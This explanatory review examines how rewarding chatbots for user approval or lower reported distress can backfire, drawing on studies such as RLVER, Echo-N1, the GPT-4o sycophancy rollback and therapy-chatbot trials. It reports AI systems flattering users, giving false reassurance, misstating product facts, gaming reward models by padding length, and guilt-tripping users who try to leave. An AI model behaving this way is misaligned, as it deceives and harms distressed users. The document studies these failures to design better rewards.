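In Meta's experiment, the reward was a reaction to the chatbot. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) came closer to rewarding a change in how users feel. A team at Tencent trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations with simulated users. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user, with a personality, a troubling situation and a hidden wish. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 worked out how the character would feel and updated an emotion score on a scale of 0 to 100. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

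On a benchmark of similar conversations, the best version's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 that Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The training had little effect on the model's performance in mathematics and coding.

However, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both the training and the benchmark, so the chatbot may have learned either what comforts people in distress or what DeepSeek-V3 predicts will comfort them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the emotion score agrees with established psychological measures, but that evidence came from models that had not been trained to raise the score.

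The score is also an imperfect measure of distress, because the instructions to the simulated user define emotion partly as how much the character enjoys the conversation and takes part in it. What the character enjoys depends on their hidden wish. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wanted to hear that they were not at fault, and in 57 they wanted praise. In only 58 did they want advice on overcoming their difficulties. In another 132, they wanted help reflecting on themselves or a critical analysis of what had gone wrong, so flattery couldn't satisfy every user.

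This mix of wishes helps explain how the chatbot's style changed. Wang and colleagues rated the style from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy). The chatbot started well on the solution side, and its best version finished at about +4. That version praised users more and responded more to their feelings, while advice remained rare. If most of the simulated users had been students who wanted their rent paid, the same training might have produced a more practical chatbot.

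Some versions of the chatbot wrote out their reasoning before each reply. Those that didn't tended to settle into stock comfort, such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone", though one of them got the highest rating of any version for practical suggestions (3.77 out of 5, as judged by another language model).

The researchers also trained chatbots with simulated users who were harder to please and revealed less about their feelings and needs. These chatbots scored lower, at 66.4 instead of 79.2 with reasoning and 19.8 instead of 61.7 without it. Because the users were both stricter and more reserved, we can't tell how much of the drop came from reserve alone. But if reserve contributed, a developer would learn less about how to comfort people who hide their feelings and needs.

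A more comforting style can also make a chatbot less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked them questions with known answers on subjects such as medicine and common misconceptions. The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and 11.9 points higher when the person asking said they were sad.

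The warm models were also more likely to agree with a mistake, making 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when the question included a false belief. For example, a student in despair might write that at least landlords rarely act on unpaid rent.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Something about the warmth itself seems to have caused the errors.

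The researchers gave these models warm replies to imitate, so none of them learned from users' reactions. The experiment is relevant because hearts and simulated emotion scores both pushed chatbots towards a warmer tone, but the experiment doesn't show that those chatbots became less accurate.

### Rewards that fail during training

Developers of AI companions have struggled to build a reward for empathy that keeps working once training starts. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes several failures at the company NatureSelect. The team first had leading language models judge whether a reply sounded human-written, and used the judgments as a reward. The reward kept rising while the replies became strange. The team then tested three leading 2025 models on these strange replies, and the models identified only 12.5% to 32.3% of them correctly, though people could identify them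 easily.

Another failure involved a reward model for empathy, which picked the better reply in 98% of held-out test pairs. But when the team trained a chatbot on its scores, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum allowed length within a few training steps. The better replies in the reward model's training data were usually longer, so it had learned to favour length. A different reward model, which wrote out its reasoning and compared each reply with a reference answer, scored 93.3% on a stricter version of the same test but made training much steadier.

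High accuracy on existing conversations is poor evidence that a score is safe to use as a reward. Software that estimates students' distress well from last year's chats could still fail once a chatbot trains on its estimates, because the chatbot will produce conversations unlike any in last year's data.

Zhang and colleagues also criticize the simulator used in *RLVER* because the same model plays the user and scores the conversation, which they think invites bias. They separate the two roles in their own evaluation, where their chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 difficult conversations and the model they started from succeeded in none. But their evaluation isn't fully independent either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the conversations and had also written the reference answers that the chatbot learned to beat.

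### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming overly agreeable involved GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

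The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but the episode doesn't show how much they did on their own.

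Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had made daily and weekly return visits a key measure of success, according to a New York Times investigation described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. One version of the update, known internally as HH, did best in trials because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it.

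A company can favor chatbots that bring users back without using return visits in training. If it builds several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that brings the most people back, it selects for whatever made them return. That could be useful help, flattery, or a worry that the last conversation didn't settle.

The Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused, and the April update was in use for only a few days. The Decoder reports that the older version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too.

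The update seems to have encouraged people to express more distress, almost the opposite of teaching them to hide it. If a chatbot validates a user's anger at their landlord, the user may give it a thumbs-up and write something angrier. A reward for lower expressed distress would have penalized such replies. Rewarding approval can therefore teach a chatbot different behavior than rewarding calm, and most of the evidence from deployed chatbots concerns approval.

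### Harm that users rate highly

Users may also approve of conversations that work against their interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead someone to believe false things, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that their family is spying on them, declare their partner toxic, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

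Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. Claude more often contributed to false beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought than by inventing something.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't prove that people prefer such replies, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users.

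A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't their own, and many of these users expressed regret. Ratings seem to fall when people notice the harm. A student falsely reassured by a chatbot about eviction hasn't noticed any harm yet, and is unlikely to go back and change the rating when a court letter arrives.

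Sharma and colleagues tested whether training on people's preferences would make such replies more common. They used a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to select the best one. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. A reward that covers more than users' approval may avoid making the problem worse, but it didn't correct the problem in this test.

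### Whether any of these chatbots taught people to hide distress

None of these studies shows a chatbot teaching people to hide distress. Most couldn't have detected it, because their only measure of how people felt was how those people reacted to the chatbot.

The design of the experiment at Tencent rules out masking, although its use of an emotion score as the reward makes it look the most relevant. The simulated user's score goes straight to the training program, whatever the character says in the conversation, so even a reserved character who reveals less to the chatbot has its full score recorded. The masking term M in the equation E = F − M is therefore always zero, and the chatbot could gain nothing by getting a simulated user to pretend to feel better. Real users can understate their distress, for example by typing a 3 when they feel an 8.

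The simulated users in the therapy conversations rewarded support for a harmful wish, and nobody asked them how distressed they were. The thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT and Claude users show that people like agreement, but not what those people kept to themselves.

Meta's experiment comes closest, because it involved real people and the chatbot became quicker to end conversations. A person who gets a cheerful goodbye instead of a question has less opportunity to talk about their distress, but that isn't the same as learning to hide it. Meta could have checked whether users who mentioned a problem were less likely to mention it again with the versions trained on hearts. A drop could mean that those users felt better, so Meta would also have needed to ask some of them privately how they were.

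None of these developers trained a chatbot on real users' ratings of their own distress, the setup that would most closely match the worry about distress scores. Masking might be the easiest way for such a chatbot to earn reward, or it might matter less than flattery and stock comfort, which can lower a distress rating without anyone pretending.

Researchers could start with a cheap test on simulated users. They would give each user separate scores for felt and reported distress, and program a small minority to report less than they feel whenever the chatbot sounds brisk or keeps repeating the same advice. They would then reward the chatbot only for lowering reported distress and track both scores. If reported distress fell much further than felt distress, and mainly in that minority, the chatbot would have learned to make users hide their distress, much as it learned to identify the 2% of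 users who rewarded bad advice. Only studies of real people could show how many react this way.

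## Whether chatbots that make people feel better leave them better off

The developers who trained chatbots on hearts and thumbs-ups recorded users' reactions to replies but didn't check how those users were doing a month later. Clinical trials follow people for longer. Chatbots built for therapy seem to reduce depression modestly, and in one large trial of an app with a chatbot, the benefit lasted six months. In trials of general-purpose chatbots, people liked the conversations and often followed the advice, but there is little evidence that their well-being improved as a result.

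### Mood, symptoms and use

A developer can measure a user's mood at the end of a chat, their symptoms some weeks later, or how much they use the chatbot. Symptom questionnaires cover a longer period than a mood rating. On the PHQ-9, for example, people report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms of depression. The table describes four invented students who are all behind on their rent.

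| What the student does | Mood at end of first chat | Symptoms two months later | Chats in the second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the hardship form, gets the money and stops | Worse | Better | 0 |
| Sorts out the rent, then returns for help with a budget | Better | Better | 8 |
| Feels soothed each night until the worry returns | Better | No change | 25 |
| Finds the chatbot useless and gives up | No change | No change | 0 |

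A developer who counts chats would be proudest of the student who is soothed every night, and the mood rating wouldn't correct the mistake.

### Chatbots built for therapy

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on mental health dialogues curated by experts. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104). National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the average changes in depression on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27.

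| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% fall in depression symptoms among people who used Therabot. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, since people on the waiting list also improved, by about half as much at eight weeks. The groups still differed substantially, by 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, and only seven people withdrew.

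The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and people told to wait may rate themselves less generously than people given something new. About 27% of participants were also receiving other treatment. Staff checked Therabot's replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot. The Therabot group could also keep using the chatbot after the fourth week, so the eight-week scores don't show what happens when people stop.

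A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) used a harder one, a digital workbook. CBT teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that keep them distressed. The researchers, who work for the company Limbic, gave 540 Americans with symptoms of anxiety or depression either Limbic's chatbot app or the workbook, which had the same exercises. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

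This is the clearest case of heavier use without a matching improvement in symptoms. A company looking only at usage figures would have concluded that the chatbot was far better than the workbook. Anxiety did fall more among people who chose the app's guided therapy sessions, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

A general chatbot may reduce depression about as much as one built for therapy. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no treatment in 147 people over three weeks. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 0.47 standard deviations more with the therapy chatbot than with no treatment, and by 0.44 more with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a reliable effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. Only 39% of the therapy chatbot group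 completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The study was a pilot with no later follow-up, and its groups were too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good.

Two other recent trials compared AI with human help. In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), people taking an internet CBT course expected to improve more with a human therapist, but their social anxiety fell almost as much when AI gave the feedback. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students had less anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI than after 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy.

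### Results after six and twelve months

The best evidence that benefits can last comes from a 2026 study in Mexico, which Zijtregtop summarizes in *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*. Manuela Angelucci and two colleagues recruited 1,964 women with at least mild distress and randomly offered some of them Mindsurf, an app based on CBT. Over six months, mental health was about 0.3 standard deviations better among the women with access. For every eight women offered the app, about one fewer had at least moderate depression. Women with access also slept more and missed fewer days of work, which suggests that the benefit went beyond their answers to questions about mood.

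In the first week, 82% of the women used Mindsurf. By three months only 22% did, but the benefit persisted. Extending access beyond three months increased use without further improving mental health. A developer who treated falling use as failure would have misjudged the app. But Mindsurf also has a mood diary and audio exercises, so the trial can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a year-long American trial that found no benefit. The 400 participants were from racial or ethnic minority groups and were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got a maternal health chatbot and the other half got a monthly children's book. After 12 months, the groups differed by 0.10 points on an anxiety questionnaire and 0.23 points on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. The confidence intervals rule out an average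 benefit of much more than a point on either. But the participants joined because they were pregnant or had a baby, not because they were distressed, so many may have had little room to improve.

Results from meta-analyses are mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies of depression and found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.17 to 0.62). In eight studies of anxiety, the reduction was only 0.03, indistinguishable from zero and far below Therabot's result. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, found a similar reduction in depression (0.43), but the result for generative chatbots alone was too uncertain to show an effect.

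Much of this pooled evidence concerns older chatbots that follow rules or pick from stored replies. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* concludes that robust evidence for chatbots built on language models is still lacking. A program that follows a fixed script can't drift towards flattery or stock comfort during training, so its success is weak evidence that a chatbot that has learned from users' ratings would also help.

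### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings use a general-purpose one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to different kinds of topic.

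People spent the most time with the expressive voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. With time held equal, they also ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. So a version that people use more isn't necessarily worse for them. (The voice itself affected how long people talked, so holding time equal makes the comparison less clean than the random assignment suggests.)

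Within the trial, though, people who talked for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Fang's team set only a minimum amount of use, so people having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the drop as well as ChatGPT could. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants received $100 for completing the trial, so their use is also a poor sign of what they wanted.

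### Advice that people followed

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to have one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. About 95% of them answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

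Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Immediately after the conversation, their well-being was slightly lower than that of people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey. People who followed advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. It may only show that people with the energy to act on a suggestion tend to be doing well.

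If a developer rewarded the score at the end of these conversations, training would push the chatbot away from people's problems and towards their hobbies. Rewarding the later survey results instead would favor neither topic. Talking about a problem brought no later benefit to make up for being less comforting at the time, though someone who wants chatbots to work on causes might have expected one. But one conversation is a weak test, and three weeks is a short time to change jobs or repair a marriage.

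### Wanting more while liking it less

The institute's longer trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), tested whether a chatbot that behaves like a friend is good for people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, by adjusting its internal numbers. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table shows how much higher people scored with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

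| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chats were | 7.4 points out of 100 |
| Mood after each chat | 2.5 points |
| How helpful the chats were | 0.2 points (not reliable) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations (not reliable) |

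The warm versions made people feel a little better after each chat and want more chats, but made no detectable difference to their emotional health. The trial was large enough for the 95% interval to exclude an effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. The warm versions may still have helped some people, because the participants came from the general population and many had little distress to relieve.

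The appeal also wore off. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would have overestimated how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later. Meanwhile, people felt sadder each week when their conversations ended. In 23% of participants, this sadness grew while their liking for the chatbot declined. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person developed this pattern.

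The researchers also randomly assigned conversation topics. People who discussed personal and emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. In a comparison that wasn't randomized, a separate group who had only one conversation all month did about as well as those who discussed personal and emotional matters, so these conversations may mainly have failed to help rather than directly caused harm.

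### Engagement as a business goal

Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising have a reason to keep people chatting, whether or not it helps them. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. One said every chat ended with a series of questions, and another complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word." A third told the chatbot to stop asking questions, and it replied that it wouldn't bother them any more.

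These users couldn't know why the chatbot behaved this way. A closing question might come from a plan to increase use or from training that rewards thoroughness. Meta's training on hearts, by contrast, made the chatbot say goodbye too soon. With only eighteen regular users, the study also can't show how common such experiences are, and its recruitment left out people who had tried a chatbot once and given up.

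The interviews add another reason people come back, which is that they have nowhere else to go. Some had lost their insurance or couldn't afford a therapist. One didn't want to tire their friends with complaints. They described real help from chatbots, including cheap support at hours when no therapist was available, and many kept going despite worries about dependence. One man who cut back after using a chatbot for hours at a time said he felt something like withdrawal. Return visits alone don't show a company whether a user is being helped, lacks alternatives or worries about dependence.

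Some companion apps pressure people when they try to leave. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues reported that popular apps often answered a goodbye with guilt, a plea to stay or a hint about something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting for longer, mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The extra minutes would improve engagement metrics, but the replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that maximizes session length may lose customers.

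Companion chatbots may be no harder to stop using than other phone apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

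### Surveys that link chatbot use to poor mental health

People who use chatbots heavily for comfort tend to be more distressed than people who don't, but this doesn't show that chatbots caused their distress. In the Israeli survey, people in severe distress were much more likely than other users to have turned to AI for support, as one would expect if distress leads people to chatbots. Chatbot use could also cause distress, for instance if someone stays up chatting until four or stops phoning friends, and both could be true of the same person. Something else could also cause both, such as losing a job, which could leave someone depressed and with a lot of free time to chat.

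Following people over time helps to establish which change came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because people have less contact with each other. This mechanism is plausible, but a divorce can also reduce someone's human contact, make them unhappy and lead them to an AI companion. No survey can rule out every event of this kind. In the year-long trial of new and expectant parents, the chatbot group as a whole was no more anxious than the group that got books. Heavier users of the chatbot were more anxious, probably because worried parents had more questions.

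News reports sometimes drop the distinction between a link and a cause. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers a paper that links extensive chatbot use to addiction-like attachment and worsening symptoms, alongside short-term reductions in loneliness. Its headline says chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, which is a stronger claim than a link.

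### How long a trial would have to last

Many trials have been too short to show whether people are better off. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features*, a review of CBT chatbots, includes early trials that lasted two to four weeks. A month is long enough for a chatbot's novelty to fade, as it did with the warm versions of Llama. Opinions can shift within days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, and repeated use changed how close and useful it seemed more than personalization did.

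A year is a reasonable minimum for a trial. Depression often lifts by itself within months and often returns, so researchers running a shorter trial can mistake a temporary improvement for a recovery. A year also covers every season and allows time for a dispute over rent to reach a court or be settled. Slower harms, such as losing touch with friends, could take two years or more to appear. Researchers should keep measuring for some months after people lose access to the chatbot, because otherwise they can't distinguish a lasting improvement from one that depends on continued use.

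Such a trial would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the gain from showing therapists their patients' scores, researchers need about 700 people in each group at the end. If 30% drop out, they have to start with 1,000 in each. Drop-out can also make a chatbot look better than it is if the people who stop answering have done worse than the rest, as patients with missing scores tended to in England's therapy services.

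The control group is also a problem. Kuta and colleagues asked theirs not to use any chatbot for psychological help for three weeks, but few people would keep to that for a year. Researchers could instead give everyone a chatbot and randomly assign the version, as Kirk and colleagues did. They would have to keep the difference between versions the same each time the company updates the underlying model. Researchers couldn't learn this way whether having a chatbot is better than having none, but they could find out whether the version that makes people feel best at the end of a chat also leaves them best off a year later.

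## How feedback can be designed so that it does not reward masked distress

A year-long trial could show which version of a chatbot leaves people best off, but developers change their models far more often than once a year. They need a reward that arrives sooner and that a chatbot can't easily earn by getting people to mask their distress. Most available designs block one easy way to get a good score but leave others open, and few are supported by evidence from people in distress.

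### Asking again later

The simplest change is to ask about distress some days after the conversation and reward that answer instead. In the invented example with ten units of effort, a chatbot that puts all ten into addressing causes lowers the student's distress from 8 to 5 within a week. One that puts all ten into masking gets the student to report a 3 that night while still feeling an 8.

What the second student reports a week later depends on whether they are still masking. If a fraction p of the masking persists, it lowers their report by 5p, so

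report after a week = 8 − 5p.

The chatbot that worked on causes gets a report of 5. Follow-up therefore favors the right chatbot only if 8 − 5p is more than 5, so p must be below 0.6.

| Masking that persists (p) | Report after masking | Report after work on causes | Chatbot that follow-up favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | The one that worked on causes |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 5 | The one that worked on causes |
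| 0.6 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 5 | The one that taught masking |

The cut-off of 0.6 is the effect of one unit of real help (0.3) divided by the effect of one unit of masking (0.5). If help were half as effective, p would have to be below 0.3. Follow-up is therefore least reliable where a chatbot can do least about the causes, as with grief or chronic pain.

The size of p probably depends on why the student masked. A student who typed a 3 because they wanted to go to bed has no reason to keep masking a week later, but one who has learned that an 8 brings a paragraph of helpline numbers still has a reason to. Having someone other than the chatbot ask may also help, since people rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself.

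Asking users later how they feel, and scoring the chatbot on their answers, removes the reward for relief that is gone by morning and for ending a conversation when distress happens to dip. But many users won't answer. If training ignores missing answers, a chatbot scores best when the users it failed never reply. A developer could instead pay a small random sample of users to answer, and count a missing answer as no improvement.

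The company also has to store contact details for people in distress and link each answer to a conversation. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for training chatbots to serve long-term well-being. They recommend that users opt in to such follow-ups, and that developers use the answers for evaluation first and for training only once someone has validated them.

### Showing people the outcome before they rate

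False reassurance earns a good rating because the student rates it before finding out whether it was true. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed simulating the outcome before the rating is given, which avoids waiting for the real one. In the main experiment, a language model played a customer who asked a shopping chatbot about products and then decided whether to buy one. The simulated customer judged the chatbot only after learning whether the product met the customer's needs.

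When Liang's team trained chatbots on judgements made before the outcome, satisfaction rose but purchases got worse. One chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the screen resolution the customer wanted. The team then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained in one way or the other. Each person rated the service twice. Before the second rating, those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirements.

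| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The method works because a chatbot can change what customers expect but not the outcomes the simulator generates for them. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, since the chatbot still gains nothing by making customers too hopeful. In the student's case, the simulator could have a court letter arrive before requesting a rating, so the chatbot would no longer be rewarded for claiming that landlords rarely act.

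A simulator can easily check a screen's resolution, but its predictions of a student's life in two months are only guesses. A chatbot could exploit any consistent error in those predictions. If the simulator predicts that every student who receives a form will send it off, the chatbot will learn to hand out forms. Simulated outcomes cost little and need no private data, but a developer would have to compare them with what happened to some real users.

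### Scoring candour apart from improvement

A student who comes to trust a chatbot may start to express more distress. Suppose they feel an 8 but first report a 5. One chatbot gets them to open up and helps a little, so they end by honestly reporting a 7. Their felt distress has fallen by 1 point, but their reported distress has risen by 2. With another chatbot, they still feel an 8 at the end but report a 4, and that chatbot gets credit for a 1-point fall.

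A developer could avoid rewarding masked distress by not penalising the chatbot when reported distress rises during the conversation, and by scoring candour separately. An independent interviewer would ask the student that evening how they feel, and the candour score would be the gap between that answer and the last rating the student reported to the chatbot. If the student is honest with the interviewer, the gap is 0 for the first chatbot and 4 for the second. The developer would then judge improvement from a later follow-up.

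Simpler versions of this idea backfire. Measuring improvement from the highest distress rating in the conversation, instead of the first, would reward a chatbot for upsetting people before soothing them. Rewarding the amount people disclose would encourage prying. The interviewer avoids both problems but can't detect distress that the student hides from everyone, and people who fear being sent to hospital will hide it from an interviewer too. Interviews are also expensive, so a developer could afford to interview only a sample of users.

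### Daily life and other people's accounts

Follow-up questions can cover whether the student slept, ate, went to class and sent the form. People have less reason to be polite about these facts than about their mood. The Mexican trial of a therapy app, for instance, measured missed days of work as well as mental health.

Functioning is still a proxy. A chatbot rewarded for attendance could push an exhausted student to attend lectures, and the bus drivers who pretended to be cheerful all day were functioning by any ordinary measure. The answers are also still self-reported. Bank or university records would be harder to fake, but few students would want a chatbot company to have them.

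A friend or relative might notice that the student looks thin. But students who hide distress from a chatbot may also hide it from a sister, and other people can underestimate suffering, as many doctors do with pain. If someone else is worried, that is a good reason to ask the student again, but a student's own distress rating of 8 should stand even when nobody else is concerned.

Contacting relatives can also do harm. Most of the young Americans who used AI for mental health advice had not told a parent or a doctor, and some users live with the person who causes their distress. A developer should therefore contact only people the user has named for this purpose.

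### Keeping a measure out of training

A developer who collects several measures can train on some and keep others out of training. If the rewarded score improves while the others stay flat, the chatbot has probably learned to improve the score without helping. Most trials of progress feedback in therapy lacked this check.

The developer can use the withheld measure to detect that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from teaching people to mask distress. The measure works only if nobody uses it to choose which version to release. Suppose a company trains ten equally good versions and releases the one with the best withheld score. By chance alone, that version will score about 1.5 standard errors better than the average version. If the company does this with every update, the measure becomes a target even though it is never used in training, as reportedly happened with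 return visits at OpenAI.

Such a measure is safer for blocking a bad release than for choosing between acceptable ones. Anderson and colleagues also recommend repeating the well-being tests after each major update to see whether a chatbot has become more likely to agree with users. The extra cost is modest if the company already runs follow-up surveys, though managers who can see the score may find it hard not to treat it as a target.

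### Limits in place of weighted sums

Developers often combine several scores into a weighted average. A higher comfort score can then offset the accuracy a chatbot loses by giving false reassurance. Suppose one version scores 6 out of 10 for both comfort and accuracy, and another scores 9 for comfort and 4 for accuracy. With equal weights, the second version has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. If the developer instead picks the most comforting version that scores at least 5 for accuracy, the second version is excluded and the first is chosen.

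Anderson and colleagues want limits of this kind on unjustified agreement, encouragement to escalate, and manipulation. A limit on how often users stop mentioning an unsolved problem would protect candour more directly. But training tends to push a chatbot up to any limit, and the chatbot can exploit errors in the software that checks whether it has crossed one. Somebody also has to decide how much false reassurance is acceptable. A weighted sum requires the same decision but leaves it implicit.

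Two recent training methods also try to stop a high score on one measure from making up for a low score on another. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score how well a chatbot understands the user, how well it expresses that understanding, and how the user would probably receive the reply. It combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary mean of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. A fourth score, from a bystander's viewpoint, penalizes replies that are vague, long-winded or inaccurate.

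When the researchers gave the bystander score little weight, the chatbot began to produce fawning replies that didn't solve the problem. When they removed it, warmth on a test of emotional intelligence rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but the overall score fell from 66.6 to 64.9 out of 100. The chatbot had scored 60.1 before training.

However, the score for how the user would receive a reply also rewards engagement. To get 4 out of 5, a reply must meet the user's hidden need, and the example reaction is from someone who got useful help and plans to try it. To get 5, it must leave the user "Grateful and Eager to Continue" and perhaps willing to come back. A reply would probably score higher if it moved a student to tears and kept them talking than if the student thanked the chatbot and left to fill in the form.

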